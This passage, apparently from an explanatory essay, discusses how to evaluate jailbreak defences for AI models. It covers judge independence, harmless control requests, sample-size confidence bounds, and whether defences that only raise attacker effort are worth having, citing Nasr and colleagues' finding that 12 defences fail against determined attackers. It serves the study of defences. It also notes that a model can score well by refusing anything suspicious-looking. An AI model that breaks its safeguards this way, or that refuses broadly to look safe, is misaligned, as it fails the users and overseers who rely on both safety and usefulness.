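- The results show the success rate after one try, five tries and many more, along with the share of requests that never succeeded.
- The judge is unrelated to any filter in the defence, and people check a random sample of its verdicts. Refusals, misunderstandings, vague answers and useful harmful answers have separate counts.
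- Harmless requests match the harmful ones in wording and in the kind of picture, so that a model cannot score well by refusing anything that looks suspicious.
- The developers release the defended model, or at least keep a fixed version available for others to test.

The number of test requests also matters. If no attack succeeds on any of 40 test requests, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 requests. Both figures assume that the requests are a random sample of what attackers want and that attackers keep using the same methods, so testing more requests can't make up for a weak attack.

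Even a test with all these features could not prove that a defence is robust. Nasr and colleagues make this point about experiments in general, and say that in a good evaluation, researchers try as hard as possible to break the defence and fail.

Some defenders reply that this standard is too high, because a defence can be worth having even if it only makes attacks harder. If an attack succeeds on 20% of tries, and each failed try has a 5% chance of getting the attacker's account closed, the attacker has an 83% chance of succeeding before losing the account. If a defence cuts the success rate to 1%, that chance falls to 17%. Someone who tried long enough would still get through, but many people would give up or get caught. Nasr and colleagues themselves say detectors are limited but useful, because they stop some unsophisticated attackers.

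This argument works best for a hosted service that can watch its users and close their accounts. It is much weaker for an open model, which an attacker can run privately as often as they like. It also assumes that each attacker has to do the work themselves. If one expert publishes a jailbreak that works for many requests, everyone else can use it with almost no effort.

A developer who argues that a defence makes attacks impractical for most people should measure how many tries and how much time, money and skill an attack takes with and without it. High attack success rates alone cannot settle the question. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and did not set out to study how hard each defence was to break. Their results show that the 12 defences do not stop a determined attacker, but some of the defences might still have made attacks impractical for most people.
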